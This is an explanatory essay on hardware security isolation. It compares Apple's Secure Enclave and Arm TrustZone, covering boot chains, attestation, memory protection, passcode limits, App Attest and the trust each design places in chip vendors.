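# Apple Secure Enclave, Arm TrustZone and trust in the hardware vendor

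## What on-processor isolation is meant to guarantee

Apple's Secure Enclave and Arm TrustZone both set aside a protected area in the main chip of a phone, laptop or server to keep encryption keys, fingerprint data and other secrets from the operating system. The main chip is usually a system on chip (SoC), one piece of silicon that combines the processor with other units such as graphics, memory control and security hardware. Apple builds the Secure Enclave into its own products, and *The Secure Enclave*, a page of Apple's security documentation, lists every iPhone since the 5s among them. Arm includes TrustZone in processor designs that it licenses to other chipmakers. Anyone who relies on either protection has to trust a vendor, meaning the company that designs or makes the security hardware, signs its code or certifies its keys. Apple fills nearly all of these roles on an iPhone, while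 several companies may share them on a phone with TrustZone.

### Why the operating system is not enough

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory to programs, drives the hardware, and keeps programs from reading one another's memory, but the kernel itself can access all of that memory. Pixel Envy's *Exploring the Secure Enclave* quotes the programmer Mike Ash, who concluded that anyone who gets into the kernel controls the whole machine, including all of its memory and any keys stored there. On an iPhone too old to have a Secure Enclave, that control extended to the routine that checks the passcode.

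Linux developers have traditionally assumed that attackers are in ordinary programs, or outside the machine at a network connection or a USB port, according to Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*. Defences built on that assumption protect the kernel but offer little once an attacker controls it.

Attackers can also target the firmware, the software that starts the machine before the operating system loads. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report of the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of LoJax, malware that came to light in August 2018. Because it was in the firmware, it survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and virus scanners running in the kernel did not detect it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware makers, cloud companies and software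 developers, states in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that each layer of a computer is only as secure as the layers beneath it, which is an argument for putting the protection in the silicon. The Consortium's list of parties that then no longer need to be trusted includes suppliers of operating systems, drivers and peripherals, as well as service providers and their administrators, but not the maker of the processor.

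### Secure boot and measured boot

Checking what runs on a machine requires hash functions, digital signatures and certificates. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and any change to the file gives a different number. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The checker learns whose public key it is from a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a certain company or device. Certificates form chains, in which a vendor's root key signs the certificate of a lesser key, which in turn signs the certificate of the key in a particular phone. Anyone who already has the root's public key can check the whole chain.

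A machine with secure boot runs only signed code. At power-on, the processor starts with instructions in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. These instructions check the signature on the next piece of software before handing control to it, that piece checks its successor, and so on up to the kernel. The Secure Enclave starts the same way. According to Apple, if the signature on its small operating system is wrong, the enclave stays unusable until the next chip reset.

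In measured boot, each stage takes a hash of the next one (a "measurement"), stores it where later software cannot alter it, and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is. A modified kernel will start normally, but its hash will be in the record.

Many machines use both secure boot and measured boot. The difference matters for trust because under secure boot whoever holds the signing key, often the vendor, decides what may run, while measured boot leaves that decision to whoever reads the record afterwards.

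Both begin with a root of trust, a component or key that everyone has to assume is correct because nothing beneath it can check it. Bartock and colleagues advise keeping it as small as possible. They point out that putting the root in fixed hardware makes it hard for an attacker to change but may also prevent its maker from repairing a flaw.

### The four guarantees

The other guarantees depend on memory isolation. A hardware-isolated area is usually called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the Confidential Computing Consortium defines by three properties: outsiders cannot view its data, alter its data or alter its code. Outsiders include the operating system, administrators and anyone with physical access to the machine. The definition requires only "a level of assurance" of each property.

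Isolation is also meant to let software use keys that it cannot copy. A program asks the hardware to encrypt or sign something and gets back only the result. Apple states that the Secure Enclave's hardware keys are invisible even to the enclave's own operating system. Malware in the kernel may still be able to request signatures for as long as it controls the device, but it cannot copy the key and keep using it elsewhere after the owner has removed the malware.

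Hardware can also bind data to one device or to one state of the software. Each Apple chip contains a unique key that is used in encrypting storage, so files moved to another device are unreadable. Since the A10 chip, some keys also depend on the hash of the enclave's operating system. If that software is altered, its hash changes, and the resulting key cannot decrypt the old data.

The last guarantee is attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about its own identity and the code it has loaded. It lets a remote party check what is running. Not every TEE offers it. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists it as an optional feature of a TEE, but defines "confidential computing" as computation in an *attested* one. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, leaves out TrustZone because TrustZone does not itself measure and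 remotely attest the code it protects.

### Where the protected code runs

Designers have put the protected area in several places. The Secure Enclave is a separate processor on the same SoC that handles only security work. TrustZone is a mode of the main processor, which switches between a "normal world" for the operating system and a "secure world" for sensitive code. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised component that keeps keys and records what software a machine has loaded. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, while a firmware TPM is software that provides the same functions in a TEE on the main chip. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole rented computer, including its operating system, from the company that runs the server. The word "enclave" is used for all of these. ANSSI notes that it can mean a protected region on a shared processor or a physically separate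 component with its own processor and memory.

Confidential virtual machines are used in data centres, not phones. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a cloud company runs many of them on one server under a control program, the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read all their memory. The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory under a separate key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts it only inside the chip. AMD, Intel and Arm each have a version. Customers can move existing software in without rewriting it, and ANSSI links the approach's growing popularity to that convenience. However, customers must trust a much larger body of code, part of which comes from the cloud company itself. ANSSI found that, as of October 2025, no cloud offering let a customer check every step of such a machine's start-up, because the first code to run inside it was not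 the customer's.

### What the guarantees leave out

Isolation does not make the isolated code correct. An attacker can still guess a weak password inside a confidential virtual machine, for example. A measurement identifies a program but is not evidence of its quality. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, argues that a software hash gains meaning only through something like an audit or the publication of the code.

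Availability is not guaranteed either. The Confidential Computing Consortium puts denial-of-service attacks outside the scope of today's TEEs, and it could hardly do otherwise, since the operator can cut the power. Some designs give up availability on purpose. If an integrity check on its memory fails, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts, and newer iPhones erase the passcode-protected data once someone exceeds the limit of ten passcode attempts.

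Isolation also does not ensure that a program's input is correct. A TPM protects its keys, but the Confidential Computing Consortium points out that it cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives are correct. An isolated program that gets a false figure from the operating system will process and sign it as it would a true one. For confidential virtual machines, ANSSI recommends treating everything that arrives from the host as untrusted, including interrupts and device drivers, which ordinary kernels trust.

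### One attestation, step by step

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023. It sets out the roles in remote attestation without prescribing a protocol. In one example, a bank refuses to deal with a system unless it knows the system is in a good state. That system could be a customer's phone.

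1. Before the sale, the manufacturer arranges for the phone's protected hardware to hold a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is an *endorsement*, and the manufacturer is the *endorser*.
2. The phone asks the bank to make a payment. The bank is the *relying party*, which will act on the outcome. It turns to a *verifier*, either a server of its own or an outside service.
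3. The verifier sends the phone a random number that nobody could have predicted, a "nonce".
4. The phone, as *attester*, collects the measurements of its software, and the protected hardware signs them together with the nonce. The result is the *evidence*.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and the measurements against a list of expected values.
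6. The verifier reports to the bank, and the bank decides whether to pay.

Without the nonce, an attacker could record the evidence of a healthy phone, take the phone over, and replay the recording for years, because its signature would stay valid. A signed timestamp would also prevent this, but many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock. Even a fresh nonce shows only that the hardware signed the evidence after receiving the nonce. The measurements may date from the last restart, and the phone's state can change a moment after signing. Birkholz and colleagues say the aim is to narrow this gap to something the verifier can accept. Somebody also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group remarks that a verifier does nothing for security if it only files attestations in a log that nobody reads.

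The manufacturer does most of its part in attestation before the phone leaves the factory. It supplies the certificate and the root key for checking it, and typically the list of expected measurements too. It often also wrote the first code that runs, and the phone can't produce evidence about that code because nothing ran earlier to measure it. In the RFC's terms, a root of trust is a component that has to be trusted on the basis of an endorsement instead of evidence. Anyone who copies the attestation keys in the factory, or gets a false key certified there, can forge evidence that passes every check. A verifier can narrow its trust by storing the keys of specific devices, but someone must first have asked the endorser about those devices or analysed the hardware. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) concludes that attestation shifts the question of trust to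 the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence without eliminating it, which seems right.

### Four adversaries

The value of this isolation depends on the attacker. Isolating memory and keys is best suited to stopping remote malware that tries to take over the kernel. A thief, by contrast, has the device but not the passcode.

The operator is the party that runs the machine, either a cloud company and its administrators or the owner of a phone. From the bank's side, a phone's owner can be an adversary. Birkholz and colleagues note that a phone's user often must not be able to extract the attestation key, because the user could forge evidence with it.

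Sources disagree about how far the protection holds against an operator or thief with tools. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes simple physical attacks in its scope, such as reading out chilled memory chips or tapping the wires between components, but excludes long invasive work with equipment such as an electron microscope. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks altogether, and it tells users who fear a targeted attack by their cloud provider to switch providers or buy their own machines. For servers, ANSSI's account is the safer guide, because the Consortium describes the aims of a whole class of products and acknowledges that actual chips vary. In phones, however, the Secure Enclave has circuits that stop it when the voltage or clock frequency leaves the safe range, which makes sense mainly as a defense against someone holding the device.

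The sources agree that isolation is not meant to protect against the remaining adversary, the vendor. The Consortium excludes attacks during chip manufacture and key injection. ANSSI explicitly excludes the manufacturer, its supply chain and state-level attackers who work through them.

| Guarantee | Remote malware | Thief | Operator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated memory | Yes | Partly, where the chip encrypts memory | Yes, against software attacks | No |
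| Keys that stay inside | Yes, though malware may still use them | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Data bound to device or software | Yes, if the malware alters measured software | Yes, the main defence | Partly | No |
| Attestation | Yes, for changes to measured software | Little: a stolen phone still attests correctly | Yes, the main purpose | No: the vendor certifies the key |

Each recent Apple chip has a unique key. Apple says that the Secure Enclave generates this key itself during manufacture and that neither Apple nor its suppliers can read it, but customers have no easy way to check this.

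A server's operator can also be its chip vendor, and the Trusted Computing Group observes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. This weakens one reason to trust attestation, which is that the company running the server and the company certifying its chips would have to collude to deceive a customer.

All of these designs require trust in some vendor, so the argument is over which vendor and how many. Apple's approach is based on the view that a single designer in charge of the chip, software and signing keys leaves the fewest gaps. Arm's is based on a shared architecture that many chipmakers can build and many software firms can use. Supporters of the discrete TPM prefer to keep the keys and boot record on a separate chip that follows a public standard. Others want designs that outsiders can inspect, or several independent roots of trust, so that no single company's failure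 can break the whole system.

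## Apple's Secure Enclave and the case for a single designer

Apple designs the iPhone's processor, writes its start-up code and operating system, and runs many of the services the phone connects to. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) presents this as a security advantage, describing the shared foundation of Apple's security features as "only possible from a company that designs its own silicon" to work with its software. The reasoning is that many protections depend on several layers, and a single company can change them all together.

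Each file on an iPhone, for example, has its own key, which the phone stores with the file in encrypted ("wrapped") form. To open the file, the Secure Enclave unwraps the key, encrypts it again under a temporary key, and sends the result to the main processor. The main processor passes it to the AES Engine, hardware between the flash storage and main memory that uses the standard AES cipher to decrypt the file as it is read. The Secure Enclave creates the temporary key each time the phone starts and sends it to the AES Engine over dedicated wires. The kernel therefore never holds the file's key in usable form, although it can read the decrypted contents once they reach main memory.

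This needs special wiring in the chip, a file system that handles wrapped keys, and security software that works with both. A phone maker that bought its chip and operating system from different companies would have to get both suppliers to design their parts to work together. Apple does something similar with the fingerprint sensor. The factory gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared key, so the main processor can forward a scan but can't read it.

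Apple also argues for keeping security hardware small, because every extra function gives attackers something else to try. The Secure Enclave's processor does only the Secure Enclave's work. It runs sepOS, an operating system that Apple based on L4, a very small kernel. Malware that shares a processor core with another program can sometimes work out that program's secrets by measuring small delays, and a separate core prevents this. Apple has compromised on this separation for face recognition, which since the A14 and M1 chips has run on the main processor's Neural Engine, a unit for machine-learning calculations. A hardware controller resets the unit each time it switches between ordinary work and the Secure Enclave's.

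### Start-up

The main processor and the Secure Enclave each have a Boot ROM, the read-only code that runs first. Apple describes the sequence as follows.

1. The main processor starts up and runs iBoot, Apple's boot loader, which assigns the Secure Enclave a region of the device's ordinary memory.
2. Before using that region, the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM generates a random key and switches on the Memory Protection Engine, which encrypts everything the enclave writes there. The key is ephemeral, and the next start brings a new one.
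3. The main processor sends over the sepOS image.
4. The Boot ROM copies the image into the protected region and then checks its hash and Apple's signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the Boot ROM hands control to sepOS. On the A10 and later chips it also locks the hash of sepOS into a register, for use in making keys.

The order in step 4 matters because malware on the main processor could swap the code between the check and the copy if the Boot ROM checked the image first. Malware can still withhold the image, which stops the Secure Enclave from working but gives the attacker no access to its secrets.

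The weak point is the Boot ROM, which Apple can't rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. An attacker who found a flaw in it might run an altered sepOS and record the hash of the genuine one. Since the A13, Apple has guarded against this with hardware called the Boot Monitor. At power-on, a hardware setting stops the enclave's processor from running anything except the Boot ROM, and the Boot ROM can't change that setting directly. It has to send the Boot Monitor the address and size of the sepOS it has loaded. The Boot Monitor then resets the processor, hashes the code itself, changes the setting to permit that code, and starts it.

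The same thing happens whenever more code becomes executable during start-up. Each time, the Boot Monitor adds to a running hash, which also covers critical security settings, and the final value goes to the hardware that makes keys. A compromised Boot ROM could still load bad code, but Apple says the design aims to prevent it from misreporting which code it loaded. In an earlier edition of the same guide, Apple (2024) wrote slightly more firmly that the key binding "can't be bypassed".

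### Memory protection

The Secure Enclave keeps its working data in the same memory chips as everything else, so the data must be protected against anyone who might read or change it there. Encryption keeps the contents secret. To detect changes, the Memory Protection Engine stores an authentication tag beside each block, a short value computed from the block's contents and a secret key. When the Secure Enclave reads the block back, the engine recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who alters the block can't produce a matching tag without the key.

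However, an attacker could record a block and its valid tag, wait for the Secure Enclave to update the block, and then put the old pair back. The tag would still match. If the block records that the device has just locked itself, restoring the previous version might make the device appear unlocked.

The A11 added protection against this kind of replay. It gives each block an anti-replay value that changes with every write, and uses that value to compute the block's tag. An attacker could try to restore the old anti-replay value too, so the chip arranges these values in a tree where each level protects the one below. The top of the tree is in a small memory inside the Secure Enclave, where outsiders can't write. Every write updates the path from the block to the top, and every read checks it. If an attacker restores an old block, the check fails and the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests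 until the device restarts. The tree lets the chip use a little internal memory to protect a much larger region outside.

The older A8, A9 and A10 chips, and the T2 security chip in later Intel-based Macs, encrypt and authenticate the Secure Enclave's memory but do not prevent replay.

### Keys tied to the chip and its software

The Secure Enclave has two root keys. The UID (unique ID) is different in every device, and the GID (group ID) is the same in all devices with a given model of chip. Only the UID can tie data to a single device. The GID is also a more valuable target, because anyone who extracted it from one device would have it for the thousands or millions that share it.

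Apple says that since the A9, the Secure Enclave has generated the UID with its own random number generator and written it into fuses on the chip, all inside the enclave. Apple therefore claims that neither it nor its suppliers can read the key. Debugging interfaces can't read it either.

Apple calls the keys that also depend on the enclave's software "OS-bound". In outline:

key = f(UID, hash of sepOS)

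Here f is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the key to the UID. The binding helps against an attacker who gets a phone to run an old version of sepOS with a known flaw. The old version has a genuine Apple signature, so the signature check alone would not necessarily stop it, but the old version would derive the wrong key and the data would stay encrypted.

The same binding also limits Apple. Apple holds the signing key and could sign a sepOS with weaker protections. The FBI demanded something similar in 2016 for the operating system of an older iPhone. If the design works as Apple describes, the weakened sepOS could not decrypt data sealed under the previous version unless the phone's owner had authorised the change.

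Legitimate updates run into the same obstacle because they also change the hash. Apple's solution, Sealed Key Protection, also covers measurements of the main operating system and firmware. Before an update, Apple signs a manifest that lists the new version's measurements. While the old version is still running, the hardware can unseal the key and encrypt it again for the device's state after the update. Apple points out that other systems, which lack such a reliable list, make users suspend the protection while they update the firmware, and that an attacker can tamper with the firmware during that time.

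This is the guide's most concrete support for a single designer. It doesn't quite prove that only one company can do it, because the mechanism relies on the signed list, and independent suppliers could in principle publish compatible lists. But they would all have to do so for every update, while Apple can coordinate its updates internally.

The owner authorises an update by entering the passcode, which creates a one-time token that unlocks the user's keys after the restart. The token expires after 20 minutes if the owner is installing the update immediately, and can last up to 16 hours if the phone is to install it later. The binding therefore protects against software changes the owner hasn't authorised, but much less against a bad update that Apple has signed and the owner accepts.

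### Guessing a passcode

A six-digit passcode has only a million possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all quickly. iPhones can rely on such short codes because the Secure Enclave limits the number of guesses.

Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later contain a second-generation Secure Storage Component, a tamper-resistant part that holds "counter lockboxes" and communicates with the Secure Enclave over an encrypted link. When the owner sets a passcode, the Secure Enclave combines it with the UID and sends the result to the component, along with the maximum number of attempts. The component generates a random number (a "salt") and combines it with the value it received and its own secret key to produce two outputs. It stores the first, a verifier, to recognise the right passcode later. It sends the second, the lockbox entropy, back to the Secure Enclave, which needs it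 to decrypt the user's data.

For each later attempt, the component proceeds in this order:

1. It adds one to the counter.
2. If the counter is now above the maximum, it erases the lockbox.
3. Otherwise it repeats the calculation and compares the verifier with the stored one.
4. If they match, it returns the lockbox entropy and sets the counter back to zero.

The component counts each attempt before checking the passcode, so a thief can't avoid the count by cutting the power. If it checked first, a thief could cut the power after a wrong guess but before the failure was recorded, and keep guessing indefinitely. Erasure is permanent because the component doesn't store the lockbox entropy. It has to recompute the entropy from the salt each time, which it can't do once the salt is erased.

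On an iPhone the limit is ten. Ten different guesses at a random six-digit code succeed with probability

10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. For a four-digit code it is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. Many people don't choose at random, so a thief who tries birthdays and obvious patterns first will do better than this. The thief also has to wait. The Secure Enclave imposes a delay of one minute after the fourth wrong entry, and the delays grow to eight hours after the ninth, adding up to over 12 hours before the tenth guess. Restarting the phone only restarts the current delay.

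Without the limit on attempts, an attacker could soon find a six-digit passcode by guessing. Apple sets the calculation so that each attempt takes about 80 milliseconds, so trying all one million six-digit codes on the phone would take about 22 hours. Trying every six-character code of lowercase letters and digits would take about five and a half years.

If the encryption depended on the passcode alone, a thief could copy the phone's storage and guess offline, dividing the work among many computers. A thousand machines, each no faster than the phone, would try every six-digit code in 80 seconds. The UID prevents this because each guess has to go through the one chip that holds it. Encrypted backups on a computer don't have that protection. Apple slows each guess at a backup password by repeating the calculation 10 million times, but it acknowledges that an attacker could in theory spread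 the guessing across many computers, and it recommends a strong password.

The passcode protects less once the owner has unlocked the phone. By default, the key for third-party app data stays in memory from the first unlock after a restart until the next restart, even while the screen is locked. Apps can choose a stricter class, whose key the phone discards shortly after it locks. Since iOS 18.1, the Secure Enclave has monitored how long a phone has stayed locked, and after a prolonged period the phone restarts, which clears the keys from memory. On a Mac, the limit on password guesses doesn't apply after the user has logged in, because malware could otherwise destroy the owner's data by entering wrong passwords.

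### What outside developers can use

App developers can create and use keys in the Secure Enclave, but they can't import existing ones. Apple's documentation is inconsistent about which types of key are available. *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* still limits developers to P-256, a widely used kind of elliptic-curve key that can sign data or help two parties agree on a shared secret. *SecureEnclave*, a reference page for Apple's programming library CryptoKit, adds ML-KEM, a newer method of agreeing on a secret that should withstand quantum computers. The page doesn't list ML-DSA, the corresponding signature method, but *Enhancing your app’s privacy and security with quantum-secure workflows* has sample code that creates ML-DSA keys in the Secure Enclave. In *Get ahead with quantum-secure cryptography*, a talk for Apple's developer conference, Yun (2025) also says that the Secure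 Enclave supports ML-DSA.

| Key type | Use | Available in the Secure Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Signatures and key agreement | Yes |
| ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 | Agreeing on a shared secret | Yes, since the version 26 operating systems |
| ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87 | Signatures | Yes, since the version 26 operating systems |

In *Secure Enclave Cryptokit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple support engineer who signs as Quinn explains that the Secure Enclave wraps each of these keys so that only it can use the key, and the app keeps the wrapped copy. Many developers wrongly think the keys are stored inside the enclave. Quinn at first believed that each key was also tied to the app that made it. A developer then reported using a wrapped key in a second program, either signed by a different developer or not signed at all. Quinn repeated the test with two apps on iOS 26.4.2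 and agreed.

The hardware ties a key to a device, and the operating system is responsible for keeping it from other apps on that device. Malware that has taken over the kernel could presumably copy a wrapped key and have the Secure Enclave sign with it on the same phone.

Developers can make such abuse harder by requiring that the phone be unlocked before a key can be used, or that the user authenticate with a fingerprint, a face or the passcode before each use. For items in the keychain, the system's store for passwords and keys, they can also require that the set of enrolled fingerprints or faces has not changed, which stops a thief who knows the passcode from adding a fingerprint to get in. Apple says that the Secure Enclave itself evaluates these keychain conditions. The developers in the forum thread used keys with default settings, so their tests don't show a way around a requirement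 that the user authenticate.

The Secure Enclave runs only software that Apple has signed, so outside developers cannot load their own code into it. The developer interfaces offer a fixed set of operations on keys. An AI agent on an iPhone or Mac therefore runs outside the Secure Enclave, on the main processor and under the main operating system, and can at most request a signature from the Secure Enclave.

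### App Attest

Apple's App Attest service lets a developer's server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of the developer's app on a genuine Apple device, for instance to keep out modified versions of a game.

The app has the Secure Enclave create a key, then gets a random challenge from the server and asks Apple for an attestation. According to A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, Apple returns an object that certifies the key, with a chain of certificates leading to Apple's App Attest authority. The app forwards the object to the server.

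According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the developer's own server should check the certificate chain against Apple's root certificate and confirm that the object contains the right challenge. It should also check the app's identifier, its version, and how the app reached the device, since an App Store copy has a different code from a developer's test build. None of these checks compares a hash of the app's code with an expected value, so the developer relies on Apple to have verified that the app is unmodified.

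After that, the app can sign individual requests with the attested key. Each signature, called an assertion, covers the request and a counter that must increase each time, which prevents replay.

Apple warns that an attacker might use one compromised device to produce valid assertions for many modified copies of an app. It therefore offers developers a fraud metric, which Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes as an approximate count of the different keys attested on a device over 30 days. A high count suggests that the device is producing assertions for copies of the app on other devices. The metric comes from Apple's servers, so a developer who uses it depends on Apple after the device is sold as well as for the original certificate.

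App Attest came to the Mac with macOS 27. Mac owners can switch off protections that iPhone owners can't, so for Macs, servers must also check that the key's access policy requires both System Integrity Protection, which guards system files, and the strictest start-up setting. An Apple engineer says in the forum thread *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27* that the service works only for full apps that a logged-in user is running. Background processes can't use it, so an AI agent running as a background process on a Mac cannot obtain its own attestation.

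### What outsiders can check

The account above of the start-up sequence, the Boot Monitor, the anti-replay tree and the lockboxes is based only on Apple's documents. They are unusually detailed, but they are not test results, and they contain inconsistencies. For example, one guide lists the A10 as the first chip with Sealed Key Protection in one chapter and the A11 in another.

The outward-facing parts are easier to check. Anyone who runs a server can verify App Attest's signatures and certificates. The forum exchange about wrapped keys is a small example of why outside testing helps, since an ordinary developer corrected an Apple engineer's understanding of the product.

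Apple's method for deciding which devices get a certificate is harder to see. In *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, another forum thread, a developer asks whether Apple compares serial numbers or relies on a certificate built into each Secure Enclave at the factory. The developer points out that if Apple checked only serial numbers, anyone with a list of them could obtain attestations for devices they didn't have.

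Reverse engineering can go deeper, and outside researchers have found flaws in the Secure Enclave that way. With access to the code, they can confirm that it checks signatures as Apple describes. Certification laboratories can test whether encryption routines follow a standard, though a certificate covers only the version tested. Apple says it has mathematically proved the encryption routines in the Secure Enclave's public-key hardware correct since the A13, and Yun says the same of CryptoKit's ML-KEM code. Such a proof can rule out mistakes in the routine, but not a physical fault in the chip or a bug elsewhere in sepOS.

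The claim about the UID is the hardest to check from outside. If somebody secretly copied a chip's key during manufacture, the chip would behave exactly as if nobody had seen the key, so examining finished phones can't show whether the claim is true. Publishing the software, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, wouldn't show this either. An outsider would need to inspect the production process, and even that would cover only the chips made during the inspection.

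## Arm TrustZone and the case for a shared architecture

Arm designs processors, other companies turn those designs into chips, and still others put the chips into phones. Unlike Apple, none of them can change the silicon, the start-up code and the operating system together. TrustZone gives them all the same way to divide a chip in two and lets them decide what goes into the protected half.

### A general mechanism instead of a second processor

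Arm announced TrustZone on 27 May 2003 for set-top boxes, payment equipment and the next generation of smartphones (ARM, 2003). It argued that security hardware outside the processor core tended to be proprietary and hard to move to another product, and that building the separation into the core would solve this. Symbian and PalmSource, which made phone operating systems, endorsed the plan. A year later Texas Instruments (2004) announced that it would license a new Arm core to bring TrustZone to its phone chips.

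At the time, the computer industry was arguing about TPMs. *An Exploration of ARM TrustZone Technology*, a report from the Genode operating-system toolkit's developers on two and a half years of experiments, contrasts them with TrustZone. A TPM offers a fixed set of functions, while TrustZone lets a chipmaker or phone maker write whatever secure service it needs and run it on the main processor. Payments, film playback and fingerprint matching can therefore all use the same mechanism.

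In a white paper, ARM (2009) explained why it preferred sharing the main processor to adding a second one. It conceded that a dedicated security processor offers comparable security, and called its disadvantages "minor". The extra processor takes up silicon, is typically slower than the main one, and exchanges data with it through external memory, which takes time and energy. Each chipmaker also has to design and test its own hardware to keep the two apart.

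ARM's stronger objection was that hardware that protects only keys leaves other sensitive data exposed. A smartcard has no keypad, so the user types the PIN into software outside the card, where malware can read it. Protecting a film's decryption key is of little use if attackers can copy the decrypted film from the media player. TrustZone can extend protection to the touchscreen, the display and the memory that holds the film. ARM also expected that a cheap mechanism would be used to protect more things, because many are not valuable enough to justify an extra chip.

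Apple's later design partly addresses this objection because its encrypted link to the fingerprint sensor also protects an input device. But Apple controls both ends of that link. A company that buys its parts from several suppliers benefits more from a common signal that all the parts respond to. The drawback of TrustZone is that its two worlds share a processor core and caches, whereas Apple uses a separate core to avoid this sharing.

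### How the hardware separates the worlds

The parts of an SoC exchange data over a bus, the shared wiring inside the chip. TrustZone adds a signal called the non-secure (NS) bit to every read and write on the bus. It is 0 for a secure request and 1 for a non-secure one. ARM compares it to an extra address bit. A chip with 32-bit addresses behaves as if its addresses had 33 bits, with a separate range for each world.

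At any moment, each processor core is in either the normal world or the secure world. In the normal world, the hardware sets the NS bit to 1 on every memory access, and the kernel cannot change this. In the secure world, software can choose either value, so it can access both secure and normal memory.

The processor also keeps copies of recently used memory in its caches. Each cached block has a tag that records its address and its NS bit, and a request has to match both. A normal-world program therefore can't read a secure block, even though both worlds use the same cache. The tags also save time because the processor doesn't have to empty the cache whenever it changes worlds. Either world can still push the other's data out to make room for its own.

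Graphics processors and other devices can access memory directly, so TrustZone also needs protection outside the main processor. Requests from these devices also carry an NS bit, which filters on the bus check. The TrustZone Address Space Controller sits in front of external memory and rejects non-secure requests for any region that secure software has reserved. The TrustZone Protection Controller similarly restricts access to peripherals, and secure software can change its settings while the device is running. A phone could move its keypad into the secure world while the user types a password, then return it to the normal world.

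Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor, can also be assigned to either world. Debugging access can be too, so a developer can debug an ordinary app on a finished phone while the secure world stays closed to debugging.

### The software in each world

Arm processors have privilege levels called exception levels, from EL0 for ordinary programs up to EL3. An "S-" in front of a level means it belongs to the secure world.

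| Level | Normal world | Secure world |
|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Apps | Trusted applications |
| EL1 | The Android kernel | The trusted operating system |
| EL2 | A hypervisor, if the device has one | A hypervisor, on newer processors only |
| EL3 | None | The monitor, which switches between worlds |

The monitor controls switching between the two worlds. A normal-world kernel enters it with the Secure Monitor Call (SMC) instruction, and some interrupts can also trigger it. The trusted operating system loads trusted applications and isolates them from one another. Azeria Labs, a security research site, lists about ten trusted operating systems, including Qualcomm's QTEE, Samsung's Teegris, Trustonic's Kinibi and the open-source OP-TEE.

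### One signature, from the app and back

Suppose a banking app on Android needs to sign a payment with a key it created earlier. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) describes Android's part in this. *SoK*, a comparison of TrustZone with Arm's newer architecture by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, describes the switch between worlds.

1. The app asks Keystore, an Android system service, to sign the payment. Keystore learns from the kernel which app is calling and allows it to use only its own keys.
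2. Keystore holds the key in encrypted form. It sends the encrypted key and the payment data to KeyMint, which on most phones is a trusted application in the secure world.
3. To deliver the request, the kernel places it in memory that both worlds can read and executes the SMC instruction. The app couldn't do this itself, because SMC is reserved for privileged code.
4. The core enters the monitor at EL3, which saves the normal world's registers, loads the secure world's, and starts the trusted operating system at S-EL1.
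5. The trusted operating system passes the request to KeyMint at S-EL0.
6. KeyMint decrypts the key and checks the rules attached to it. If the key requires a fingerprint or PIN, KeyMint also needs a fresh token showing that the secure hardware has verified the user. Android can't forge this token.
7. KeyMint signs the payment and puts the signature in the shared memory. The trusted operating system executes an SMC of its own, the monitor restores the normal world's registers, and Keystore gives the signature to the app.

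The unencrypted key never enters the normal world. However, Android decides which app may use which key, and Google acknowledges that this binding is only as secure as the operating system. App keys on Apple devices have the same limit.

Step 3 depends on the secure world being able to read normal-world memory. This access makes passing data fast, and on some phones the secure world also uses it to check the Android kernel for tampering. But it also means a flaw in the secure world exposes much more than the secrets kept there. Huang and colleagues point out that the trusted operating system can change the memory filters, so an attacker who takes it over can switch off the isolation and reach all of the phone's memory. They also cite work in which a faulty trusted application provided a route into the Linux kernel, so adding a trusted application can make the rest of the phone less safe.

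### What TrustZone leaves to others

TrustZone does not encrypt memory. Unless the chipmaker adds encryption, someone with physical access can read the secure world's data from the memory chips. TrustZone also does not provide a device key like Apple's UID. ARM recommended giving every device its own secrets so that taking one device apart reveals nothing about the others, but the chipmaker has to create and store those secrets.

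ARM also excluded attacks with laboratory equipment and suggested adding a smartcard chip to protect anything that had to withstand them. This is a substantial concession from a company arguing against separate security hardware, though it applies only to the most valuable secrets.

Secure boot also depends on the chip. According to Genode, a chip with no way to fix the secure world's first code in place can't offer secure boot, even if it has TrustZone. TrustZone also has no standard attestation, although phone makers can write their own attestation software for the secure world.

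Even the isolation varies from chip to chip, as Genode's developers found when they ran their own operating system in the secure world of two devices. On Arm's reference board, the filter did not cover main memory, so all of it had to go to one world or the other. They gave it to Linux and kept 32 MiB of separate memory for the secure world. A tablet with a Freescale chip could divide its main memory, but the developers had to rewrite almost all the software that managed the normal world.

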